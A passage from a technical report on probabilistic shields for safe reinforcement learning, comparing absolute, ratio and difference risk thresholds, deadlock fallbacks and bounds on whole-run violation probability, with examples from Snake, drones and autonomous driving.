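The method was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake must avoid the other's body as well as its own. For each setting, 200 shield computations were timed on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest computations took minutes.

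The computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, because each additional crossing within reach multiplies the possible paths. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of the paper, gives an upper bound on the number of states proportional to h · lᵐ · lⁿ, where l is the length of the snakes, and m and n are the numbers of decision points that the two snakes can reach within the horizon. A third snake would add another factor of the same form. The bound does not depend on the size of the map, so the method can handle very large maps, but many adversaries or long horizons remain difficult.

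The method also has no guaranteed maximum computation time. If the agent reaches a crossing before the shield has been computed, it must be able to wait there safely. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the average time between decisions is longer than the average time needed to compute a shield. If every state is a decision state, there is almost no time to compute anything, and the models become very large.

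### Stored tables or computation on demand?

| | Stored table | Computation on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Compute risks for every shielded state | Supply the map and the behaviour models |
| At each decision | Look up the answer | Run the model checker on a small MDP |
| Memory | Grows with the number of shielded states | Holds only the current small MDP |
| If the map changes | Build a new table | Use the new map for the next decision |
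| If the calculation is slow | The agent starts later | The agent has to wait during the run |

Könighofer and colleagues contrast their Snake timings with the six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for the largest Pac-Man maze. The comparison favours computation on demand partly because it sets the time for one decision against the time for a whole table. At one second per decision, an online shield would use as much computing time as that table after about 20,000 decisions. Training often takes longer than this. Könighofer and colleagues, for example, trained some of their Snake agents for 270,000 steps. Waiting for the shield at each decision would considerably slow training in a simulator that could otherwise run much faster than real time.

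A table that stores the risk of every action also lets the shield apply a new threshold immediately, as Jansen and colleagues do when their agent stops making progress. A TEMPEST pre-shield table lists only the actions that passed the original test, so loosening the threshold requires a new calculation, though tightening it does not.

Computation on demand is better suited to a robot that makes few decisions in a large or changing building. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a factory where each task takes minutes. Between decisions, a shield could compute probabilities for almost 30 steps ahead. They estimate that computing a table with the same horizon would take days.

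## Should the threshold be absolute or relative?

Even when the risk of every action is known, a shield needs a rule for deciding which risks are too high. It can compare each risk with a fixed number or with the risk of the safest action in the same state. The two rules can disagree about whether to allow an action when every action is dangerous or when one carries no risk.

### Three rules

The shield allows action a in state s if the risk passes one of these tests:

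- Absolute rule: Q(s, a) ≤ ε
- Ratio rule: δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)
- Difference rule: Q(s, a) − V(s) ≤ κ

All three thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and each rule caps the risk of an allowed action. The cap is ε in every state under the absolute rule, V(s)/δ under the ratio rule and V(s) + κ under the difference rule. Raising ε or κ loosens the shield, while raising δ tightens it. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with a risk of up to twice V(s), with δ = 0.1 up to ten times V(s), and with δ = 0 it allows every action.

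Könighofer and colleagues use the absolute rule, while Jansen and colleagues use the ratio rule. Heck and colleagues test both relative rules, which they call "multiplicative" and "additive".

Jansen and colleagues write that their shield blocks an action that raises the violation probability "by more than a threshold", which suggests a difference, but their formal definition uses the ratio. A designer who set δ to 0.05, expecting to allow five extra percentage points of risk, would get a shield that allows actions with up to 20 times the violation probability of the safest action. Heck and colleagues describe the same rule as blocking increases of more than a "factor δ", although the factor in their formula is 1/δ.

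### The same thresholds in three states

Suppose a delivery drone can take a detour or a shortcut, and the risk of each depends on the weather. The table shows which routes each rule allows with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.5 and κ = 0.05.

| Weather | Risk of detour | Risk of shortcut | Absolute rule | Ratio rule | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0.01 | Both | Detour only | Both |
| Breeze | 0.001 | 0.003 | Both | Detour only | Both |
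| Gale | 0.40 | 0.75 | Neither | Both | Detour only |

In a breeze, the shortcut would cause two extra crashes per thousand flights, and the ratio rule blocks it because half of 0.003 is more than 0.001. In a gale, the shortcut would cause 350 extra crashes per thousand flights, but the rule allows it because half of 0.75 is less than 0.40.

No other value of δ solves this problem. Allowing the shortcut in a breeze requires δ to be at most one third, but blocking it in a gale requires δ to be greater than 0.53. In calm air, no positive δ allows the shortcut, because any positive multiple of 0.01 exceeds 0.

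The absolute rule gives sensible results in the calm and the breeze if the designer accepts a risk of 0.05. In the gale, both routes fail the test even though one is nearly twice as dangerous as the other, so the shield needs a fallback to choose between them.

The difference rule gives the most reasonable answers in this example, but κ has to suit the size of the risks. In a breeze, a third route with a risk of 0.051 would also pass, although it is 51 times as dangerous as the detour. A smaller κ would block that route but would also restrict the drone more in a gale, where a few extra percentage points are a smaller relative increase in risk.

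These results assume that the drone does not choose its route at random. For an agent that does, Heck and colleagues apply the test to the average risk of its choice. A drone that takes the shortcut in a breeze with probability p has an average risk of 0.001 + 0.002p, which passes the ratio test if p is at most 0.5, so the shield would let it take the shortcut on up to half of its flights in a breeze. If the difference rule used averages in the same way, the drone could take the shortcut in a gale up to one time in seven.

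### A ratio of safety probabilities

Cano Córdoba also uses a ratio, but of the probabilities of staying safe. His relative shield allows an action if its safety probability is at least λ times that of the safest available action. In his example, λ is 0.6 and the safest action has a safety probability of 0.75, so the shield allows any action with a safety probability of at least 0.45. An absolute shield with the same λ would require at least 0.6.

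The safest action here has a risk of 0.25. The relative shield allows risks up to 0.55, and the absolute shield allows risks up to 0.40. Cano Córdoba notes that any action that passes the absolute test also passes the relative one. This is not true of the ratio rule on risks, which blocked two shortcuts that the absolute rule allowed.

Despite its form, his rule behaves more like the difference rule. Rearranging the condition gives

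Q(s, a) − V(s) ≤ (1 − λ) · (1 − V(s))

The extra risk it allows is therefore 1 − λ when the safest value is 0, and shrinks as the state becomes more dangerous. With λ = 0.95, it allows the same routes as the difference rule in all three kinds of weather. The ratio rule on risks instead allows extra risk that grows in proportion to V(s).

### The ratio rule at its extremes

When the safest value is 0, the ratio rule allows only actions with a risk of 0, whatever positive value δ has, so it is as strict as a classical shield. Heck and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where every benchmark had some policy that could avoid bad states with certainty from the start, and the ratio shield never allowed a risky choice.

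When V(s) is at least δ, the ceiling V(s)/δ is at least 1, so a ratio shield allows every action. With δ = 0.5, it stops protecting the agent once the safest action has a 50 percent chance of ending in a violation.

Heck and colleagues prove that the rule can be both too strict and too loose for any δ strictly between 0 and 1. Take δ = 0.5 and suppose the designer accepts a violation probability of 0.1 over the whole run. If the agent makes a single choice, between actions with risks of 0 and 0.1, both are acceptable, but the shield blocks the riskier one. If the actions instead have risks of 0.1 and 0.14, only the first is acceptable, but the shield allows both.

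When the horizon is short, a stricter shield can put the system in more danger. For the patrol drone in the earlier example, a one-step lookahead gives hovering a risk of 0.01 and entering the gap a risk of 0. A ratio shield therefore blocks hovering and forces the drone into the gap. Once the drone is there, the shield with δ = 0.5 allows only the retreat. The drone then has to keep entering and retreating, which is far more dangerous than hovering. An absolute or difference shield with a threshold of 0.05 would at least allow hovering.

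The difference rule avoids these extremes, but its threshold is also hard to set. In many of Heck and colleagues' models, the difference shield either behaved like a classical shield or had no effect. In a power management model, where an agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out, a greedy agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479 whether or not it was shielded.

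### Deadlock and fallback

Under the absolute rule, no action passes in a state where V(s) is greater than ε. If the shield only enforced this rule, the agent would have no allowed action in such a state, which is called deadlock. Könighofer and colleagues call the states in which at least one action passes the "winning region", as in a classical shield. Unlike a classical shield, a shield with an absolute threshold above 0 does not keep the agent inside its winning region.

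An allowed action can lead out of the region by chance. Suppose an action leads to calm air with probability 7/8 and to the gale with probability 1/8. Its risk is 1/8 · 0.40 = 0.05, so it passes a threshold of 0.05, but one time in eight the drone arrives in a state where both routes exceed the threshold. If an allowed action has a risk of at most ε, the probability that it leads directly to a state with a safest value of c or more is at most ε/c. This bound is lower for more severe deadlocks.

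The agent can also leave the region with certainty if the lookahead is short. With a one-step lookahead and ε = 0.05, the patrol drone may enter the gap because the computed risk of doing so is 0. At the next step, the shield computes risks of 0.1 for retreating and 0.5 for flying on, both above the threshold.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that, as a fallback, the shield can either carry out a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking or landing, or allow only the safest action. A fixed manoeuvre is simple and engineers can test it separately, but it has to be safe in the states where the agent will need it. Braking, for example, helps a car more than it helps a drone in strong wind. Allowing only the safest action requires no assumptions beyond the shield's model.

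*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines the absolute and difference rules. If any action has a risk of at most ε, the shield allows exactly those actions. Otherwise it allows every action whose risk is within κ of the safest action's. In the drone example, this gives the same results as the difference rule, because the absolute part applies in calm air and in a breeze, and the difference part applies in a gale.

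The combined rule can loosen when the state becomes more dangerous. With ε and κ both at 0.05, a state with a safest value of 0.049 has a ceiling of 0.05. If the safest value rises to 0.051, no action passes the absolute test, so the fallback applies and the ceiling jumps to 0.101. A smaller κ reduces the jump, and κ = 0 removes it by allowing only the safest actions.

If the starting state lies outside the winning region, the shield relies on its fallback from the first step. When no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

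### Why relative rules keep the safest values unchanged

A relative rule never causes deadlock because it always allows a safest action, whose risk is V(s). This action passes the ratio test because δ ≤ 1 and therefore δ · V(s) ≤ V(s). It passes the difference test because V(s) − V(s) = 0. Jansen and colleagues also mention the safest action as a fallback for their shield, but their ratio rule makes a fallback unnecessary.

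Because the shield keeps the safest action, it also leaves the safest values unchanged. Jansen and colleagues justify this in one sentence. The full argument, for an unlimited horizon, compares V(s) with V′(s), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state in the shielded MDP.

1. V′(s) is at least V(s). Every policy that remains possible with the shield was already possible without it, so removing actions cannot create a safer policy.
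2. Let π be a policy that always takes a safest action. The shield allows everything π does. The probabilities x(s) that π reaches a bad state are the smallest solution of x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′), with x(s) = 1 in bad states.
3. The safest values V also solve this equation, because the action that π takes in s has a risk of V(s). The smallest solution is therefore at most V(s), so π reaches a bad state with probability at most V(s).
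4. Since π is available in the shielded MDP, V′(s) is at most V(s). Together with the first step, this gives V′(s) = V(s).

The risk of an action is an average of the safest values of the next states, so the risks of the remaining actions do not change either. If they did, a designer would have to recompute them after adding the shield, which might change the allowed actions and therefore the risks again.

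The proof uses only the fact that the shield leaves a safest action available in every state. An absolute shield that falls back on the safest action also does this, so it too preserves the safest values. If the fallback is instead a fixed manoeuvre, the values stay the same when that manoeuvre is always one of the safest actions, but may rise otherwise.

For a mission of fixed length, the result still holds if the shield tracks the number of steps left and uses the risks for that number. With no steps left, the minimum risk is the same with and without the shield. If it is the same with k − 1 steps left, then the shield doesn't change any action's risk with k steps left. Because the shield keeps a safest action, the minimum risk with k steps left is also unchanged.

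The result can fail if the shield restarts a finite lookahead at every step. With a two-step lookahead and δ = 0.5, the patrol drone in open air may hover, which has a risk of 0.01, but may not enter the gap, which has a risk of 0.1. The 0.01 is the risk if the drone hovers once and then enters the gap just before the horizon ends. But the shield restarts its lookahead after the first step and blocks that move. The drone therefore has to hover twice, and its lowest achievable risk over two steps is 0.0199, about twice the computed value.

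Jansen and colleagues state their theorem for an unlimited horizon but use a ten-step lookahead in their experiments. Restarting the lookahead still cannot cause deadlock under a relative rule, because an action that is safest over the full lookahead is always allowed.

### An absolute threshold for a left turn

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) applied an absolute threshold to a simulated car turning left at an intersection without traffic lights. The car had to avoid a pedestrian, another car or both. At each step it could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate.

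The specification required the car to reach a goal 20 metres past the intersection without colliding first. The shield allowed an action if the highest achievable probability of meeting this specification after taking the action was greater than 0.9999. In terms of risk, this is Q(s, a) < 0.0001, with a strict inequality instead of ≤. The risk includes never reaching the goal as well as colliding.

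Bouton and colleagues could use an unlimited horizon because the task, unlike the drone's endless patrol, ends when the car reaches its goal.

The shield's model divided positions into steps of two metres and speeds into steps of one or two metres per second. This gave 204 states for the learning car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. The shield interpolated for positions between the grid points. Bouton and colleagues suggest a more cautious threshold to compensate for the error.

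Modeling all three road users together would have required about 23 million states, so for the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, Bouton and colleagues solved the two smaller problems separately and allowed only actions that passed in both. This creates another way to run out of actions, since the two problems may each have acceptable actions but none in common. When that happened, the controlled car braked hard, which they say is always safe in this scenario. In the simpler scenarios, the fallback was the policy most likely to meet the specification.

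The experiment compared four drivers over 10,000 simulated turns each. One chose randomly among the actions the shield allowed, and another followed handwritten rules. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with the shield and one with only a penalty for collisions.

| Driver | Pedestrian: collisions / steps | Car: collisions / steps | Both: collisions / steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with shield | 0% / 77.1 | 0% / 76.3 | 0% / 87.3 |
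| Rule-based | 0.05% / 41.8 | 2.18% / 26.6 | 3.62% / 42.1 |
| Learned, without shield | 0.63% / 22.7 | 0.20% / 14.8 | 0.96% / 22.2 |
| Learned, with shield | 0% / 17.2 | 0% / 22.4 | 0% / 28.5 |

The random driver is the most direct test of the shield, because nothing else keeps it from colliding. With the shield, it had no collisions, but it took three to five times as long as the shielded trained driver. The trained driver was faster with the shield when there was only a pedestrian, and slower in the other two scenarios.

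Zero collisions in 10,000 turns does not prove that the collision probability is below 0.0001. If it were exactly 0.0001, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no collisions. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions. They also claim that their guarantee carries over to the trained policy, but a limit on the risk of each action does not, in general, limit the risk of the whole run.

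### The arguments for each approach

The main argument for a relative rule is that danger varies from state to state. Jansen and colleagues note that in some states every action carries a large risk, but one action is still safer than the others. They conclude that a shield should not choose actions by an absolute threshold. Cano Córdoba likewise says the main downside of the absolute approach is that it can leave a state with no allowed action.

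A fallback prevents deadlock, but it takes away the agent's freedom. If V(s) is above ε in most states, the shield makes most of the decisions and the agent can learn little about its task. Over a horizon of 100 steps, for example, the patrol drone faces the following risks:

| State and action | Risk at horizon 100 |
|---|---|
| Open air, hover | 0.63 |
| Open air, enter the gap | 0.66 |
| Gap, retreat | 0.66 |
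| Gap, fly on | 0.83 |

An absolute threshold of 0.05 blocks all four actions, so the fallback flies the drone. A ratio threshold of 0.5 allows all four, because both safest values are above 0.5. A difference threshold of 0.05 allows everything except flying on. An absolute threshold of 0.7 would do the same, but the designer would need to know the safest values roughly before choosing it, and would have to choose again after changing the horizon.

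The main argument for an absolute rule is that ε has a meaning outside the model. Bouton and colleagues interpret their threshold as an acceptable level of risk and suggest that regulators and government agencies could supply the safety specifications. An engineer can defend a collision risk of 0.0001 by comparing it with a legal limit or the record of human drivers. A limit of twice the lowest achievable risk is much harder to defend without knowing what that lowest risk is.

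Even Jansen and colleagues, in an example about an autonomous taxi, describe limiting the probability of a collision to 0.5 percent as a sensible specification. Four of these five researchers later co-wrote the 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues, which uses the absolute rule.

A separate threshold can also be easier to set than a penalty in the reward. Bouton and colleagues tried collision penalties between 1 and 5 for the unshielded driver. With a penalty of 5, the car stopped colliding because it never left its starting position. The unshielded driver did not match the shielded driver's combination of safety and speed at any penalty they tried.

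However, ε limits only the risk of each decision. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also use an absolute threshold, for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. They apply it separately in every state, ignoring risks the agent has already taken, because this makes the shield easier to compute. An engineer who has to justify the risk of a whole journey therefore needs a further argument.

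An absolute rule also permits risks that serve no purpose. In calm air, the shield lets the drone take the shortcut even when it is no faster than the detour, because the shield's rule does not depend on the reward. The ratio rule would prevent this, but it would also block a shortcut that saves an hour.

The absolute rule suits tasks that have a stated risk limit and in which the lowest achievable violation probability is normally well below that limit, such as the left turn studied by Bouton and colleagues. The ratio rule suits tasks in which the agent can never avoid all risk and the risks are small but vary by orders of magnitude. The difference rule is the better relative rule when some states have riskless actions and others have only dangerous ones.

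### Thresholds that vary by state

The designer can vary the threshold. Jansen and colleagues allow δ to depend on the safest value in each state, and suggest that the shield could allow only the safest action in particularly critical situations. Their warehouse shield covers only the crossings near the exit, which amounts to setting δ to 0 everywhere else. Könighofer and colleagues also propose adjusting the threshold to the state of the environment and to the agent's progress during training.

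With a variable δ, the ratio rule can reproduce the other two rules wherever the safest value is greater than 0. Setting

δ(s) = V(s) / (V(s) + κ)

gives the ceiling V(s) + κ, which is the difference rule. For κ = 0.05, this makes δ about 0.02 in a breeze and 0.89 in a gale. Setting δ(s) to V(s)/ε, or to 1 if V(s) is greater than ε, gives the absolute rule with the safest action as its fallback.

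By these formulas, the ratio rule can match either of the other rules only if δ is low in safe states and high in dangerous ones. A constant δ therefore makes the ratio rule too strict in safe states and too loose in dangerous ones.

The conversion fails when V(s) is 0 because both formulas then set δ to 0, which allows every action, including one that is certain to crash. Any positive δ in a ratio shield allows only actions with no risk, so a designer who wants to accept a small risk in such a state has to use one of the other rules.

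## Does limiting the risk of each action limit the risk of the whole run?

It does not, because the agent can take one allowed risk after another. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that under their ratio rule a series of bad choices can still make a violation very likely.

### Four acceptable risks in a row

Könighofer and colleagues show the problem with a chain of five states, S0 to S4. In each of the first four, the agent can take action A, which always leads to the next state, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and to the next state otherwise. The designer wants the probability of a violation within the four steps to be at most 0.1.

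The risk of B is 0.1 in every state, because the agent can take A from then on. A shield with ε = 0.1 therefore allows B at all four steps, and an agent that takes it every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. Even an agent that tosses a coin between A and B at each step fails with probability 0.185.

For an agent that does not randomise, no other value of ε works better. If ε is below 0.1, the shield blocks B everywhere, even though a policy that takes B once meets the designer's limit. If ε is 0.1 or above, the shield allows B everywhere. The limit allows the agent to take B only once, but a shield based only on the current state cannot take into account whether the agent has already done so.

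### Three ways to design the shield

Könighofer and colleagues ask whether the shield should allow B in S1, and consider three answers:

1. Allow B, because the agent can still keep its future risk within the limit by taking A afterwards.
2. Allow B only if the agent took A in S0.
3. Never allow B.

They choose option 1. It carries over the idea behind the classical shield, which allows any action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification. They reject option 2 because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they block actions because of risks the agent has already survived. Option 3 works in the chain, but in other models it can leave the agent with no allowed action, even when safe policies exist.

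For example, a shield that used the worst-case values would block A as well as B in S1, because taking B twice after A gives a violation probability of 0.19.

The paper acknowledges that under option 1 the agent may take B in every step and miss the specification. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the limit is meant to protect. A drone that has survived B in S0 is in the same position as one that took A, so there is no reason to treat its next choice differently. But an operator who has promised to lose at most 100 drones in 1,000 must also count the ones that crashed in S0.

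Control theorists also distinguish the two requirements. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, study controllers that repeatedly make a plan and carry out its first action. They point out that a policy can satisfy a limit for the whole mission and still, by chance, reach a state where the remaining risk is above that limit. For example, the drone with a one in eight chance of meeting a gale starts with a risk of 0.05, but its risk in the gale is 0.40. A limit on the whole run therefore does not imply the same limit in every state, and the chain shows that the reverse implication also fails.

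Wang and Gros also prove that, under a fixed policy, the remaining probability of staying safe is constant on average if missions that have already failed count as zero. For the agent that always takes B, the violation probability starts at 0.344. After the first step, it is 1 for the tenth of the drones that crashed and 0.271 for the rest. The average is still 0.344 because the crashes offset the survivors' lower risk.

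### The same problem under the ratio rule

The ratio rule blocks B throughout the chain, because the safest value there is 0. An example where the rule fails needs a positive safest value. Heck and colleagues give one with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, which the agent passes through in order. In s₀ and s₁ it can move on safely or take an action that ends in a bad state with probability 0.1. In s₂ it has no choice and faces a final risk of 0.1.

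The minimum violation probability is 0.1 in all three states, because the agent cannot avoid the last risk. If the agent takes a risky action in s₀ or s₁ and then acts safely, the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. If it takes both risky actions, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271.

Let the run limit ν be 0.2, as in one of the paper's worked examples. The paper's introduction uses 0.1, which would rule out even one risky action. With ν = 0.2, either risky action alone is within the limit, but taking both exceeds it. A ratio shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, since half of 0.19 is less than 0.1, while one with δ above 0.526 blocks both. Because the two states have the same safest values and action risks, no constant δ can allow a risky action in one and block it in the other.

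The other rules do no better. An absolute threshold of 0.2, equal to the run limit, allows both actions, as does a difference threshold of 0.1.

### How risk adds up over a run

The rules do imply something about the risk of the whole run, provided the shield counts down the remaining steps. This report derives the identity below and the bounds that follow from it, although Heck and colleagues use the same quantities in one of their proofs.

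In a mission of H steps, the safest value of the agent's current state s with k steps left is Vₖ(s). If the agent takes action a, the average safest value after the step is Qₖ(s, a), by the definition of action risk. The action therefore raises the safest value by Qₖ(s, a) − Vₖ(s) on average. We call this difference the excess risk of the action. It is 0 for a safest action and positive for any other.

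When no steps are left, the safest value is 1 if the run has reached a bad state and 0 if it has not, so its average is the probability of a violation. Adding up the changes from start to finish gives

Pr(violation within H steps) = V(s₀) + E[Σ (Q(s, a) − V(s))]

The sum covers every action the agent takes before the mission ends or fails, V(s₀) is the safest value over the full H steps, and E is the average over all runs.

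In the chain, V(s₀) is 0 and each B has an excess risk of 0.1. An agent that always takes B reaches the four choices with probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so its violation probability is 0.1 · 3.439 ≈ 0.344. In the three-state example, each risky action has an excess risk of 0.09, and the agent reaches the second one with probability 0.9, so its violation probability is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271.

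Heck and colleagues add up the excess risks along a single path, weighting each by the probability of getting that far, and call the result "incurred risk". They prove that it never exceeds the policy's violation probability minus V(s₀). The identity includes all the paths, so its sum equals this difference.

Engineers can also use it to estimate very small violation probabilities. They can simulate the shielded agent, add up the excess risk in each run, average the totals across runs and add V(s₀). If the model is right, this works even when no simulated run ends in a violation.

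### Bounds for each rule

Each rule limits the excess risk of a single action, and so limits the sum.

- Under the difference rule, the excess risk is at most κ. The violation probability is therefore at most V(s₀) + Hκ.
- Under the absolute rule, an allowed action has a risk of at most ε, so its excess risk is also at most ε. If no action passes, the fallback takes a safest action, which adds nothing. The violation probability is at most V(s₀) + Hε.
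- Under the ratio rule, an allowed action has a risk of at most V(s)/δ, so each step multiplies the average safest value by at most 1/δ. After H steps the violation probability is at most V(s₀)/δᴴ.

A step where the agent has only one available action adds no excess risk, so H can count decisions instead of steps. The chain has four decisions and the three-state example has two. The table compares each bound with the highest violation probability that the shield permits. Each threshold is the strictest one that still allows the risky actions, except in the chain under the ratio rule, which blocks them for every positive δ.

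| Rule | Chain: bound | Chain: actual | Three states: bound | Three states: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (κ = 0.1; 0.09) | 0.4 | 0.344 | 0.28 | 0.271 |
| Absolute (ε = 0.1; 0.19) | 0.4 | 0.344 | 0.48 | 0.271 |
| Ratio (any δ > 0; δ = 0.526) | 0 | 0 | 0.361 | 0.271 |

The difference bound is close in both examples. It is too high only because it counts later risks in full, even though the agent may crash before taking them. The absolute bound is much too high in the three-state example because it counts the whole risk of 0.19 for each action, although 0.1 of that risk was unavoidable. The ratio bound treats the second risky action as if it started from a safest value of 0.19, although the safest value is back to 0.1 if the agent survives the first.

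Other models reach the difference bound exactly. In one example, a drone can either land where it is or fly one street further into a storm. Landing in the starting street is safe, and each street further in adds 0.01 to the risk of landing. With κ = 0.01, the shield allows every move because it compares the next street with the current one, not with the start. After ten moves the drone faces a risk of 0.1, exactly V(s₀) + 10κ, although flying between streets carries no risk itself. An absolute threshold would block the first move whose risk exceeded ε. The ratio bound is exact when every move raises the safest value by the full factor of 1/δ. With δ = 0.5, ten such moves can turn a risk of 0.0009 into 0.92.

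Working with the probability of staying safe gives a better bound for the absolute rule. Under Cano Córdoba's relative rule, each decision keeps at least a fraction λ of the average safety probability that is still achievable, so the whole run stays safe with probability at least λᴴ · (1 − V(s₀)). For λ = 0.9, this bound is exact in both examples, giving 0.9⁴ = 0.656 in the chain and 0.9² · 0.9 = 0.729 in the three-state model. Any action that passes an absolute threshold ε also passes the relative test with λ = 1 − ε, and so does the safest action, so the same bound holds for the absolute rule with the safest action as its fallback. Wang and Gros prove a similar product bound for their controllers, in which each new plan must keep at least a given fraction of the previous plan's safety probability.

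### Splitting a run limit between the steps

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, instead start from a run limit and derive a threshold for each step. Their agents learn a task policy and a separate backup policy, which takes over when an action is too risky. Each step has its own absolute threshold, and the thresholds must sum to no more than the run limit ν. In an episode of T steps, for example, each threshold can be ν/T. For a run with no fixed end, they use shrinking thresholds with a finite sum.

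The identity shows that such thresholds limit only the risk that the agent's choices add to V(s₀), the risk that even the safest policy cannot avoid. To guarantee a total risk of at most ν, the thresholds should therefore sum to ν − V(s₀). For example, if ν is 0.1 and the safest policy fails with probability 0.04, the thresholds should sum to 0.06.

Equal thresholds quickly become strict. In the chain, ν/4 is 0.025, which blocks B everywhere, although the limit for the whole run allows one B. A threshold of 0.1 in S0 and 0 afterwards would allow B, but only in S0, so an agent that took A there still couldn't take B later. Wang and Gros describe the same difficulty with limits on the probability of being unsafe at each point in time. Under their formula, guaranteeing that a mission of 1,000 steps stays safe with probability 0.9 requires a safety probability of 0.9999 at every step. They conclude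 that probabilistic limits become almost absolute on long missions.

The loss comes from fixing the risk allowance before the run begins. Shields that track how much risk the agent has already taken can reduce this loss, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use one to keep a trained agent within the risk limit for the whole run.

### Why restarting the lookahead breaks the bounds

The identity depends on the lookahead getting one step shorter after each action. With k steps left, the shield evaluates an action using the values Vₖ₋₁ of the next states, and the next test uses those same values as its baseline. If the shield restarts a lookahead of length h at every step, it evaluates the action using Vₕ₋₁, but the baseline for the next test is Vₕ, which covers one more step and may be higher. Any increase is real risk that isn't counted in the excess risk of any action.

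A shield with a one-step lookahead can miss much of the patrol drone's risk. Entering the gap raises the drone's safest value from 0 to 0.1 but counts as an excess risk of 0, so even the strictest difference shield, with κ = 0, keeps sending it back in. The drone crashes within 20 steps with probability 0.65. The bound V(s₀) + 20κ would be 0 using the one-step value of V(s₀) and 0.17 using the correct 20-step value.

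Jansen and colleagues restart a ten-step lookahead in Pac-Man and accept that the risks they compute for actions give guarantees only for the next few steps. Wang and Gros prove their results for a horizon that shrinks towards the end of the mission and leave a fixed, shorter horizon to future work.

The absolute rule still gives a weaker guarantee. An action's risk over h steps includes the risk of an immediate violation, so an allowed action causes an immediate violation with probability at most ε. As long as at least one action passes the rule in every state the agent visits, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee no longer applies once the shield has to use its fallback, as it does when the patrol drone is in the gap.

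### When the missing guarantee matters

The risk of the whole run depends heavily on how many risky decisions it contains. If the agent could avoid all risk from the start, an absolute shield with a countdown limits the run's violation probability to at most the following values. An agent reaches these limits if every decision is like the one in the chain.

| Threshold ε | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
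|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 | over 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |

A threshold that seems cautious for one decision can thus permit almost certain failure on a long mission. The danger is greatest when the riskier action brings more reward. If B in the chain saves time, a learning agent that maximises its reward will tend to take B at every step, and the shield does nothing to discourage this.

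Short episodes are much less of a problem. In the left turn that Bouton and colleagues studied, the threshold was 0.0001, and a driver choosing at random among the allowed actions took 77.1 steps on average when it had only a pedestrian to avoid. Since each step adds at most ε, we can replace H with the average number of steps. If the shield's model was accurate, its choices could then add at most 0.0077 to the collision probability, which is 77 times the threshold but still less than one percent. The true figure was probably far lower, since there were no collisions in 10,000 turns and few steps in a left turn offer a choice whose risk is near the threshold. The added risk should also be far below the bound in other tasks where risky choices are rare.

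The limit on each action may also be what the designer needs. If a human operator or a backup controller can take over at any moment and then acts as safely as possible, the relevant risk is the risk from that moment on. An absolute shield keeps this risk at or below ε for each action it allows, where the risk is calculated before the action's outcome is known.

In experiments, threshold shields often greatly reduce the risk of a run without bringing it within a given limit. Heck and colleagues tested a difference shield on four models, with three agents and three run limits for each. The shielded agent exceeded the run limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the smaller of their two drone models, an agent that chose its actions at random reached a bad state with probability 0.962 without a shield and 0.052 with one, which met the limit of 0.2 but not those of 0.05 and 0.01.

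## Can a shield be safe and still allow every safe policy?

The threshold rules evaluate each action using only the current state. A shield that also records the run can take earlier risks into account. However, Heck and colleagues prove that for every run limit ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield, even one with a complete record, can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some agents that already respect it.

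### Two strong guarantees

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the choice the agent now proposes, and returns the choice that takes effect. The history lists the states visited so far, the choices made there and the actions that resulted. The proposed choice may be a single action or a probability distribution over several. The classical shield and the ratio rule both fit this definition, although they use only the last state of the history.

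A policy is safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most ν. At least one safe policy must exist for a shield to have any chance of success, so Heck and colleagues assume that V(s₀) ≤ ν. They then define two strong guarantees:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's policy is already safe, the shield never changes any of its choices.

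Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone. A shield that always takes the safest action is strongly safe, and one that never intervenes is strongly permissive. Alshiekh and colleagues required their classical shield to provide both guarantees, which they called "correctness" and "minimum interference".

### Why the classical shield has both

With ν = 0, a policy is safe only if its violation probability is 0. The classical shield allows exactly the actions with a risk of 0. It is strongly safe because these actions keep the agent in the winning region, which contains no bad states.

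It is also strongly permissive. If the shield changes a policy's choice at a point the policy can reach, that choice must give positive probability to an action with positive risk. The policy's violation probability is at least the probability of reaching that point, times the probability of picking the action, times the action's risk. All three are positive, so the policy was not safe.

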